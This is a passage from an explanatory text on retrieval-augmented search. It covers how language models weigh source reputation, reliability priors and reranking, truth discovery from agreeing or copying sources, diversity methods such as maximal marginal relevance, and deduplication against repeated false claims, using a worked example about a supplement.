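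Models have associations with real names that they can't have with the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested these with 1,340 news events from 2024. For each event, a model answered a question from two articles, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and cited the articles it used. The researchers computed an index of the difference:

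index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

All five models cited the left-leaning articles more often, with scores from 5% to 11%. GPT-4o's score of 9.15% means that left-leaning articles received about 55% of its citations and right-leaning ones about 45%.

The skew came mainly from the outlets' names. It shrank when Dai and colleagues removed the names, and almost reversed when they swapped them between the two articles. GPT-4o could identify an outlet's leaning from its name alone 99.8% of the time, but from an article's text only 64% of the time. Retrievers given the same articles showed little preference for either side. In an earlier audit, Yang had found a similar political lean in the citations of chat assistants and suggested that it might come from the search engine. These results indicate that the language model can add its own lean.

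Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when 12 models chose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 events. Most models picked right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Neither study measured whether the favoured articles were more accurate. If the favoured outlets had better records for accuracy, relying on their names might make answers truer, despite the political skew.

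Hiding the names would remove most of the skew, but Dai and colleagues warn that it would also make it harder for a model to tell established journalism from an unverified site. In Khan's tests, models usually treated a web address or social media handle like the outlet it resembled, which could help an impostor with a similar name. They also sometimes failed to recognise a genuine handle. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time as @apfactcheck.

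### How a reputation can outweigh the evidence

A source's reputation is most useful for filling gaps in the evidence, and does harm when it overrides evidence the model already has. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic works. The models favoured some websites over others even when the items met the same requirements. For example, most preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

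The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When models chose only one item, they chose the worse one 68% of the time if it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when the models had no clear preference between the sites.

Some of these choices may be more reasonable than they look, because a separate language model judged whether each item met the requirements from its title and snippet alone. An item could therefore fail because its snippet left out the price. Song and colleagues found model outputs that justified a choice by saying the preferred shop usually has low prices. In a test with five models, adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 percentage points. The models still chose the product from the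 preferred shop 59% to 94% of the time, so missing prices explain only part of the effect.

Models can learn in training to prefer a source because it is usually the better one. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from shops with made-up names. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in only half of the training pairs, the models showed no preference for it. A model could learn to favour well-known publishers in the same way, if most of the articles it was trained to prefer came from them.

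### When to defer to a reputation or a majority

For a question with two possible answers, a little probability shows when one good source should outweigh several weaker ones. Suppose the medical review is right 95% of the time on questions like the one about supplement X, and each other page is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the pages make their mistakes independently and that "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the start. With n pages answering yes, the odds in favour of "no" are:

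odds = (0.95 / 0.05) / (0.70 / 0.30)ⁿ

| Independent pages answering yes | Probability that the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 39% |

It can therefore be right to believe a majority over a better source, but only if the majority is large enough and its members are independent. The blog's near-copy adds no evidence, so the three pages that answer yes count as two at most. If the blog and the shop both took the claim from the manufacturer's press release, all three pages count as one. In that case, a model that counts them separately would put the probability of "no" at 60% when it should be 89%. If pages on this subject are wrong more often than right, even independent agreement is evidence against their answer.

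Different websites can share a source, so counting sites can overstate the independent support for a claim. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts two sources as independent only if they rest on separately gathered evidence, such as different interviews, measurements or datasets. By this standard, two reporters who each speak to witnesses of the same fire are independent, but ten newspapers that print one agency's account are not independent of each other.

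Medical researchers have a similar rule, because one clinical trial can produce many papers. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, treats the trial as the unit of evidence and links all the papers about it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models give too much weight to papers from the same trial as separate evidence. Removing copied text would not solve the problem, because these papers have different titles and wording and may report different results.

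Reputation also has limits, and is most useful when the source has a good record on the subject in question and no stake in the answer. Khan and colleagues found that their models' choices depended somewhat on subject. The models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Schuster and colleagues point out that a fixed ranking of source types can fail too. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although he was an individual and *Pravda* an institution. Lobbyists can also capture a government agency, and people mistreated by an institution may know more about it than its official reports contain.

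## Reranking by source reliability

A search system can take a source's reputation into account before the model reads anything. The simplest way is to give each source a number in advance, called a reliability prior, and multiply each page's similarity score by it:

score = similarity × reliability prior

Multiplying similarity by the prior is a rule of thumb, because similarity scores aren't really probabilities. If similarity were the probability that a page answers the question, the prior were the probability that the page is accurate, and the two were independent, the product would be the probability that the page both answers the question and is accurate.

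The expert panel's reliability ratings can serve as priors for the five pages about supplement X. Using these priors changes the order of the pages from A, B, C, D, E to D, E, A, B, C.

| Page | Similarity × reliability | Answer on the page |
|---|---|---|
| D, a medical review | 0.80 | no |
| E, a health agency | 0.71 | no |
| A, a health blog | 0.45 | yes |
| B, a near-copy of A | 0.44 | yes |
| C, a shop | 0.34 | yes |

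With a cutoff of three, two of the three pages the model receives now give the true answer. None did when the ranking used similarity alone or similarity multiplied by popularity. The formula scores each page separately and ignores copying, so with a cutoff of four the model would also receive the blog's near-copy and have two pages for each answer.

The formula can also promote pages that barely fit the question. Similarity in the example ranges only from 0.75 to 0.90, while the priors range from 0.4 to 1.0, so the priors largely determine the order. A health agency's flu vaccine page with a similarity of 0.50 would score 0.475 and outrank the blog. Reranking only a shortlist of close matches reduces this problem.

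### A test on 120 health documents

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the formula on 120 health documents and ten queries about subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions. They set the priors by hand for each source type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written text. For each query, the system took the 15 most similar documents, multiplied their scores by the priors and kept the top five.

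The average share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But a document counted as relevant if it matched the query's topic, whether or not its content was true. The reliable sources in this small collection may simply have covered those topics more often.

A better test of accuracy used ten false documents that the researchers had written to match the queries and labelled as user posts or AI-written text. Reranking reduced their average share of the top five results only from 0.32 to 0.28. The number of false documents fell for four queries, stayed the same for four, and rose from one to two for the remaining pair. The researchers suggest that the priors sometimes pushed down harmless documents with low ratings, which made room for false ones. For example, a false user post moves up relative to an accurate document from an unknown source. The overall improvement could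 easily be due to chance because there were only ten queries. The test also did not have a language model write answers from the results.

The test also assumes that a system can recognise poor sources from their metadata, such as a source-type label. When the researchers gave false documents the labels of reliable sources, the priors were less effective at keeping them out. A web address is harder to fake than a label, but a reputable website can still have inaccurate pages if anyone can post there.

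### Ratings, links and the model's own judgement

Expert ratings are the most direct source of priors, but they cover few websites. In the audit by Aral and colleagues, only about a fifth of the domains had a rating, and such ratings mostly reflect a site's record in news. Priors for whole types of source, like those in the health test, cover every site but give the best and worst blogs the same prior.

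Links cover far more sites than expert ratings do, but *Knowledge-Based Trust* found almost no relation between PageRank and accuracy. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) give another reason for caution in *AuthorityBench*, where they collected PageRank scores from 0 to 9 for 10,000 domains. The 34 social media platforms among them averaged 6.0, slightly more than the 378 government sites (5.7). The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, is the official source on schools there but scored only 2 because few sites link to it.

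A language model can also rate sites itself. Yao and colleagues had five small open models rate domains by name. The ratings that best matched PageRank had a rank correlation with it of 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. Where the two disagreed, the models' ratings were sometimes better. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave the Xinjiang education department a 9. But the models also overrated famous platforms. Qwen3-14B gave government sites an average of 9.0 and social media platforms 8.4, though the social media average fell to 7.6 when the model was also given some text from the sites.

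The researchers then tested whether these judgements improved answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions, such as whether vitamin D effectively prevents heart disease and cancer, and collected ten web pages for each. The models answered using either all ten pages or the top three, ranked by relevance, by usefulness for answering the question, or by the authority of the source, judged from its web address alone. The table gives the share of correct answers.

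| Model | All ten pages | Top three by relevance | Top three by usefulness | Top three by authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

Selecting by authority raised accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points, while selecting by relevance lowered it for four of the five models. This is fairly direct evidence that judging sources can make answers truer. The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects prone to misinformation and mixed pages from sites with high and low PageRank. The models are also small and old by current standards. The filter used the models' own ratings, so the result doesn't show that a filter based on links would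 work as well.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

A system can also estimate reliability by checking sources against one another. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this without knowing the right answers. They prepare a set of factual questions, and a language model answers each one from every source separately. The calculation then has four steps:

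1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer and choose the answer with the largest total.
3. For each source, find w, the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, leaving out questions it doesn't cover. Its new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

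In step 3, N is also the largest possible number of different answers. A source that guessed at random among N answers would match the chosen answer about 1/N of the time, so its weight would be zero.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) contains an example that can be used to test reranking by source reliability. Five websites list the employers of five computer scientists, and only Site 1 lists all five correctly.

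| Scientist | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suciu | U. of Washington | Microsoft | U. of Washington | U. of Washington | U. of Wisconsin |
| Halevy | Google | Google | U. of Washington | U. of Washington | U. of Washington |
| Balazinska | U. of Washington | U. of Washington | U. of Washington | U. of Washington | U. of Washington |
| Dalvi | Yahoo | Yahoo | U. of Washington | U. of Washington | U. of Washington |
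| Dong | AT&T | Google | U. of Washington | U. of Washington | U. of Washington |

If only the first three sites, which work independently, vote with equal weights, the majority is right about the first four scientists, but there is a three-way tie on Dong. On those four, Site 1 matches the majority answer every time, Site 2 three times and Site 3 twice. Their new weights are 2, 1.25 and 0.5. Site 1's answer for Dong therefore wins in the second round, and all five answers are correct.

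In tests with simulated sources, this method did about as well as one that used the sources' true reliability. In one case, two sources dated the return of the television series *Shameless* to November 2018 and a third to November 2017. A simple majority vote would have given 2018. But the first two sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the third had 0.89, so the weighted vote gave the correct year, 2017.

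The method also works with many sources. With 1,000 simulated sources, consulting only the four most reliable among those with relevant information gave 76.8% correct answers and reduced the text to process by 99%. Consulting all of the sources gave 78.0%, and choosing the four most reliable without checking for relevance gave only 68.9%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against results from Google News. The estimates were 17.5% (true figure 16.5%), 53.9% (60.6%) and 66.0% (73.8%). However, the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news results may have included articles that had already established whether the claims were true. The researchers acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialised subjects, which have few sources to compare.

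### When sources copy one another

Estimates of reliability based on agreement can be badly wrong when sources copy each other. In an example from Berti-Equille and colleagues, Site 4 copies Site 3 exactly, and Site 5 copies it with one change. With equal votes, these three sites outvote the other two on Halevy, Dalvi and Dong, so three of the five chosen answers are wrong.

Applying step 3 to these answers gives the best site a low weight:

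| | Correct answers | Matches with the chosen answers | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| Site 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Site 3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 |
| Site 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 |
| Site 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 |

The next round makes the error harder to correct. The wrong answer for Halevy won by three votes to two in the first round, and now it wins by 11 to 1. Hwang and colleagues tested simulated sources that differed only in how often they were wrong, not in how much they copied, so the good results may not carry over to the web.

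Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Two accurate sites will often agree even if they work independently, but two independent sites are unlikely to make the same series of mistakes. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare this to a teacher who finds the same wrong answers on two pupils' tests. But the system must already know which answers are wrong. DEPEN, a method described in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating who copies from whom, and gives less weight to a likely copier's vote. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), a site can also copy indirectly, through a site that copies from another.

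### Credibility from a single set of results

CrEst, a method by Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, needs no test questions and no record of a source's past answers. It compares the pages retrieved for one query and gives higher credibility to those whose embeddings are close to the others. The method assumes that there is an unseen "true" document and that most of the retrieved pages are close to it. For pages i, j and k, it estimates:

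squared distance from i to the true document = ½ × (dᵢⱼ + dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the embeddings of pages i and j. A page's credibility is 1 divided by its estimated squared distance from the true document.

Suppose the health blog and its near-copy are 0.1 apart on this measure, and each is 0.9 from the medical review. The blog's estimated distance from the truth is then ½ × (0.1 + 0.9 − 0.9) = 0.05, which gives it a credibility of 20. The review's estimated distance is ½ × (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1) = 0.85, which gives it a credibility of about 1.2. The blog's credibility score is 17 times the review's because one near-copy agrees with it.

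Supplying CrEst's scores to Mistral 7B raised its accuracy on four standard question sets by about 2 to 7 percentage points. Gemma 7B improved by more than 20 points on three of them but got 4 points worse on the fourth. Many of the poor documents in such sets lack the answer, and detecting those is easier than detecting a well-written falsehood. In a test that replaced correct answers in the documents with wrong ones, the correct and altered documents became harder to tell apart as the share of altered ones rose.

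Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, and it may be on average, but it is likely in a data void, where most of the pages can come from whoever is spreading the false claim.

### Reputable errors and unknown experts

A prior helps a false claim if the claim comes from a reputable source. In 1998, the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and did not retract it until 2010. Berti-Equille and colleagues mention that vaccination in Britain fell significantly because of the rumour. The priors from the health test would have given the paper 0.95, ranking it above a blog that correctly criticised it. Research agents already find false claims more persuasive when they come from a prestigious institution, and the prior would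 have added to this problem. But other journals and health agencies would also have ranked high, so the model would probably have received good evidence against the claim once they had published it.

Priors also become outdated if a source changes. Hwang and colleagues point out that a hacker could take over a reliable account and publish large amounts of false information before the next update.

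Reranking can also place an expert's page too low simply because the source has no rating. In the health test, unknown sources got a reliability score of 0.35, lower than blogs. A specialist's page with a similarity of 0.90 would then get a final score of 0.32 and rank below a blog post with a similarity of 0.70, which would get 0.35.

A standard statistical rule handles missing evidence better:

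prior = (correct claims + 1) / (checked claims + 2)

A site with no checked claims starts with a score of 0.5. Its score rises to 0.8 if three checked claims are all correct, while a site with 90 correct claims out of 100 gets 0.89. A new site can therefore earn a high score quickly, whereas PageRank can be slow to reflect the rise of new authorities, according to Yao and colleagues. But a publisher with a bad record could return to 0.5 by registering a new domain. A lower starting score would discourage this but would also put honest new sites at a disadvantage.

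### Good sites on the wrong subject

A source can be excellent on one subject and poor on another. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, therefore scored types of source separately for ten subjects, from 1 (unsuitable) to 5 (highly suitable). These are four of the subjects:

| Subject | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
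| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums get the top score for programming, where users can test one another's solutions, and the bottom score for medicine. Using one prior for all subjects would make either the programming answers or the medical ones worse. A panel of 100 specialists, ten per subject, gave ratings that closely matched the researchers' own, with a correlation of 0.94.

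The researchers then collected answers from ten search-augmented models to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 27.1% were to sources with a suitability score of 1 or 2. For most models, the rate was nearly twice as high in medicine, law and finance as in other subjects.

An unsuitable source doesn't necessarily lead to a false answer. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, although some cited the U.S. National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs. The 27.1% isn't an estimate for everyday use, because Seo and colleagues chose communities where expertise matters and companies have an incentive to influence opinion. They also couldn't download many forum pages, which may be good or bad sources depending on the subject.

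The search tool seems to affect the suitability of sources more than the language model does. Differences between the five providers accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability between models, and differences between two models from the same provider for the other 4%. If this holds more widely, changing the ranking should help more than switching to a larger model. But better sources wouldn't stop a model from misreporting them. GPT-5 had a low rate of unsuitable sources (8.0%) but a high rate of citations where the page didn't support the answer (42.3%). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. An earlier audit of AI Overviews also found little relation between the quality of sources and whether they supported the claims.

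### Old pages on good sites

Scoring a site separately for each subject still gives its best and worst pages on that subject the same prior. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rated 3,996 individual pages from 12 search and AI systems on relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, clarity of layout, the accountability of the author and the owner, and the site's reputation.

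Freshness had almost no correlation with the other seven measures, including reputation. Among the 12 systems, Google's top results had the fourth-highest average reputation but the lowest average freshness. A health agency's page from before the first good trials of supplement X would have the same prior as its current page, 0.95, even if the old page gave the wrong answer.

The true correlation may be higher, because a language model did the scoring and was worst at judging freshness. On 45 pages that two graduate students had also rated, its freshness scores were off by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.37 for factual accuracy. One of the researchers works at GenseeAI, whose search tool came third overall, but this has little bearing on the freshness result.

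A ranking could account for the reliability of each page as well as that of its source. For example, it could lower the score of a retracted paper, or of an old page on a subject where the facts have changed. But someone would have to decide how large each penalty should be, and an age penalty would wrongly lower the score of an old page that is still correct.

### Entrenchment and control

One objection to reliability priors is that they favour sources that already have a good reputation. A site that rarely reaches the top results gets fewer readers, links and citations, and perhaps fewer chances to be shown to be reliable. There is a small example in the health test, where Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried adjusting the priors after each query, using simulated feedback based on the correct relevance labels. After ten queries, the prior for government sources had risen from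 0.90 to 0.995, while the prior for blogs was still 0.50. Source types that never appeared in the top five received no feedback, so their priors couldn't change.

Reliability estimates based on agreement can also penalise sources that are right to disagree. If one scientist discovers an error that every textbook repeats, their page will lose weight because it disagrees with the chosen answer. But giving every dissenter equal weight is also dangerous, as the vaccine rumour showed.

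A second objection is that whoever sets the priors can influence which pages the model receives. If someone lowered the medical review's prior from 1.0 to 0.4, its score would drop from 0.80 to 0.32, the lowest of the five. With a cutoff of three, the model would then receive the health agency's page, the blog and the blog's copy, so two of its three pages would give the false answer. Users who see only the finished answer could not notice the change. A high prior for all government sources would also favor a government on questions about its own conduct, where it has the greatest interest in the answer.

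Defenders of priors can reply that no ranking is neutral. Similarity favours pages that use the same words as the query, and link counts favour famous sites. Commercial search engines already use quality signals with secret weights, so a published table of priors would at least be open to criticism. However, publishing it would also show people who spread false claims which kinds of source to imitate.

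Entrenchment also depends on what the prior measures. An unknown site can rise if the prior is based on checked claims, but a prior based on fame mostly rewards sites that are already well known. To build records for new sites, the system must sometimes select pages from sites with little or no record. It could reserve one of ten places for them, much as Pandey and colleagues proposed adding some randomness to search rankings. With a cutoff of three, one reserved place would be a third of what the model reads, so it might be better to check new sites separately before they appear in answers.

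A system could also apply strong priors only where mistakes are harmful and facts can be checked. Seo and colleagues rate every type of source at least 3 out of 5 for everyday life, but they rate forums and blogs 1 for medicine and law. Questions of opinion may have no correct answer to measure a source's record against, so a reliability prior has little justification there.

These replies address the worry about entrenchment more convincingly than the worry about control. Competing rating services would limit each other's power, but the company that runs the search would still choose which ratings to use. If users could choose instead, some would pick the service that agrees with them. A record of checked claims also depends on who does the checking, which matters most on disputed subjects, where people also disagree about which checkers to trust.

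## Diversity constraints and independent sources

Reranking by reliability multiplies the scores of the health blog and its near-copy by the same prior, so the two stay next to each other in the ranking. Any ranker that scores each page separately has this weakness, because pages with almost the same text get almost the same score. If one is above the cutoff, the other usually is too. With a cutoff of ten, ten copies of one article could fill every place, and the last nine would add no new information.

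Many copies have innocent causes. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mentions documents that share a passage, indexes that store one passage under several identifiers, and systems that fetch the same document through both keyword and embedding retrieval. Deduplication software can remove exact copies by comparing the text. Near-copies are harder to remove because the system must measure how similar the pages are.

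### Maximal marginal relevance

The usual method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) credits to a 1998 paper by Carbonell and Goldstein. It chooses pages one at a time, each time taking the page with the highest value of:

w × similarity to the query − (1 − w) × highest similarity to a page already chosen

The weight w ranges from 0 to 1. At w = 1 the rule gives the ordinary ranking, and lower values emphasize diversity more. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, note that two popular toolkits for building search-augmented systems offer MMR as a single switch, with no guidance on when to use it.

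For the five pages about supplement X, suppose the blog and its near-copy have a similarity of 0.95. The shop's page has a similarity of 0.7 to each of them, the medical review and the health agency's page also have 0.7, and all other pairs have 0.5. With w = 0.5, the values at each step are:

| Page | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Answer on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a health blog | **0.45** | | | yes |
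| B, a near-copy of A | 0.44 | −0.035 | −0.035 | yes |
| C, a shop | 0.425 | 0.075 | **0.075** | yes |
| D, a medical review | 0.40 | **0.15** | | no |
| E, a health agency | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.025 | no |

With a cutoff of three, the model now receives A, D and C, so the true answer appears once. But choosing the review lowers the agency's value from 0.125 to 0.025, because the two pages resemble each other. MMR penalises the agency for agreeing with the review just as it penalises the near-copy for copying the blog.

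The result also depends on the weight. With w = 0.9, the rule picks A, B and C again. Combining MMR with reliability priors works better in this example. If similarity × reliability replaces similarity to the query and w is 0.5, the order becomes D, E, A, C, and the blog's near-copy comes last. But the agency's page only narrowly takes second place, scoring 0.006 against the blog's −0.025.

MMR could remove a correction, because a page that quotes a false claim at length and then refutes it may have an embedding very close to that of the page it refutes.

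### Wording, site, viewpoint and evidence

Pages can differ in wording, website, viewpoint (the answer they give) or evidence. The blog and its near-copy are on different sites but have nearly the same wording. The blog and the shop use different words, yet both may have taken the claim from the manufacturer's press release. The medical review and the health agency have the same viewpoint. They provide separate evidence if each relies on its own clinical trials, but not if the agency's page only summarises the review.

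Limiting search results to one page per website would still leave many copies in place. Metales and colleagues examined 150 pairs of news articles that their software had flagged as near-copies from different outlets. In 52 pairs, both outlets had used the same news agency story. In 40, the outlets had the same owner, and in 22, they had both run other licensed content, such as a syndicated column. Eight pairs came from press releases and one from a site that republishes articles. The other 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices.

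Correct answers can also have weak sourcing. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a correctness check, but 85 (33.2%) lacked supporting citations from at least two independent origins. Another 32 failed to mention a conflict between their sources. Dependent sources didn't harm these answers, but a false claim with the same citations would have looked just as well supported.

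### How much a copy is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each page is right 70% of the time. An independent page that gives one answer multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. An exact copy of that page leaves the odds unchanged, because it gives the same answer as the original whether or not the original is right.

| Pages that agree | Probability that they are right, if independent | Probability that they are right, if all copy one page |
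|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% |

Often nobody knows whether a page is a copy. Suppose there is an even chance that the second page copied the first. Both pages then give the right answer with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.595, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.195. When the pages give the same answer, it is right with a probability of about 75%, which is closer to the 70% for a copy than to the roughly 84% for an independent page.

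The calculation requires independent errors, but pages can share an error even if nobody copied from anyone else. For example, everyone who credits supplement X with curing a cold makes the same mistake.

### Does diversity improve answers?

Results for MMR are mixed. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a system whose answers became more accurate when it balanced relevance with diversity. But *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* found that MMR consistently worsened rankings in collections on specialised subjects. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), MMR scored lowest of the retrieval methods for keeping answers relevant to the question (0.658, compared with 0.701 for a cross-encoder).

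Brouillette and colleagues found that the effect depends on how many near-copies are among the candidates. They used questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which typically require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The system chose five passages for each question, and the model Qwen3.8-27B answered from them. To create redundancy, they added copies of passages with their sentences reordered, keeping the number of candidates fixed. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The weight for MMR was 0.7.

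| Questions | Ordinary ranking | MMR | MMR only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no added copies | 50.8% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| HotpotQA, many copies | 41.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, no added copies | 63.4% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, many copies | 49.5% | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Ordinary ranking and MMR both failed on a HotpotQA question that required the articles on King George V and the 1925 Birthday Honours, a list of British awards. Ordinary ranking returned the honours lists for 1925 and four other years. MMR with a weight of 0.5 returned more varied passages, but most were useless for the question. It kept the 1925 list and added passages on Edward VII, a Marquess of Bath and two other people, but missed George V.

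On HotpotQA, MMR began to find more of the necessary passages than ordinary ranking when only 0.12% to 0.30% of candidate pairs were near-copies, or about 6 to 15 pairs among 100 candidates. However, half of the added copies were of passages needed for the answer, which made them especially likely to crowd out other useful passages. When the researchers instead split articles into overlapping passages, as many real systems do, MMR's advantage on HotpotQA was under 2 percentage points even with the heaviest overlap.

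In the last column of the table, the system uses MMR only when the top five passages are too alike. It measures this with the Vendi score, which is the effective number of distinct passages in a selection and ranges from 1 for five identical passages to 5 for five unrelated ones. The system uses MMR if the score is below the number of pieces of evidence the question requires. The researchers took that number from the datasets, but a real system would have to estimate it.

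This rule would not help with supplement X. A question about a single fact requires only one piece of evidence, and the Vendi score can't fall below 1, so the system would keep pages A, B and C, which together score about 1.6 and give the false answer. The rule makes sense if any page that answers the question answers it correctly. If the system required two pieces of evidence for health questions, 1.6 would be too low, and MMR would bring in the medical review.

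Diversity can also help when every page contains the same fact. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave small open models up to five documents about fictional events. The documents were exact copies of one text, rewordings of it, or texts from different genres, such as a news article, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. The main comparison used 1,900 questions, and the researchers had checked that a stronger model could answer each question from any one of the original documents.

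Extra copies and rewordings did not significantly improve the answers, but documents from different genres made them 17% to 47% more accurate. Ross and colleagues also tested 252 questions for which no document contained the answer in the expected words, and concluded that the gain didn't come from one of the added documents stating the answer more clearly. A small model that misreads a blog post may read an encyclopedia entry correctly. This is a benefit of varied presentation, and doesn't show that the models can use independent evidence, because the events were fictional and the documents contained no independently gathered evidence about them.

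Removing redundancy produced only a small gain in a live system. Zhong and colleagues added a component to Baidu's AI search that merges repeated information but keeps a record of its different sources. The share of answers that passed an automatic check rose by 1.8 percentage points, and human raters preferred the new answers by a net 1.0%. A separate component that verified claims against outside evidence produced larger gains of 3.9 points on the automatic check and 4.2% in human preference.

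Few of these experiments tested whether diversity protects a model from popular falsehoods, which is the concern with popular rankings. Baidu's automatic check included factual correctness as one of five criteria. The tests by Brouillette and Ross measured correct answers, but neither added false claims, so they show only whether diversity helps a model find an answer.

### Removing copies of false claims

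Metales and colleagues tested deduplication against false claims. They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and used software to group articles that seemed to be copies of each other. A language model then decided whether to accept each claim after seeing either all reports of it, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each group. The table shows the share of claims the models accepted.

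| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in copied articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two outlets working together | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

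Deduplication prevented most of the harm from copying, though it also made phi4 accept slightly fewer true claims. The drop was larger for Llama 3.2, because repetition had also led that model to accept true claims. Deduplication did not help when two outlets agreed to publish the same lie in separately written articles.

The result for copied articles is partly circular because the researchers had used the same software to find those articles, but the results for AI rewrites don't have this problem. Both models are small, and the gains were smaller for stronger models in a simulation without full articles. In that simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of copied lies fell from 63% to 47%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 75% to 65%. Flash usually accepts a claim from a single report, so removing the other reports makes less difference. The task was also to choose what to learn from the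 news, not to answer users' questions, though the models received the evidence in much the same form.

Comparing text didn't detect any of the AI rewrites. The researchers therefore also compared names, dates, numbers and quotations:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

The software treats a later report as a copy if its novelty, the share of its names and numbers that are new, is below 0.4. In a test on real articles, the software wrongly merged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught 11 of 63 pairs in which both articles came from the same source, such as a press release, because journalists who rework a story usually add names and numbers. It also can't distinguish a report that a minister confirmed something from one that the minister denied it, if both contain the same names and numbers.

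### False balance

On a settled question, adding diverse viewpoints can make an answer worse. MMR does not take into account which pages are right. If A, B and C gave the true answer about supplement X and D and E gave the false one, the arithmetic would be the same, and MMR would replace a page that gives the true answer with one that gives the false answer. A rule that reserved a place for every viewpoint could distort the results more. With a cutoff of two, it would create what journalists call false balance, giving a rumour on one blog as much space as the findings of fifty clinical trials, and the model might report that experts disagree.

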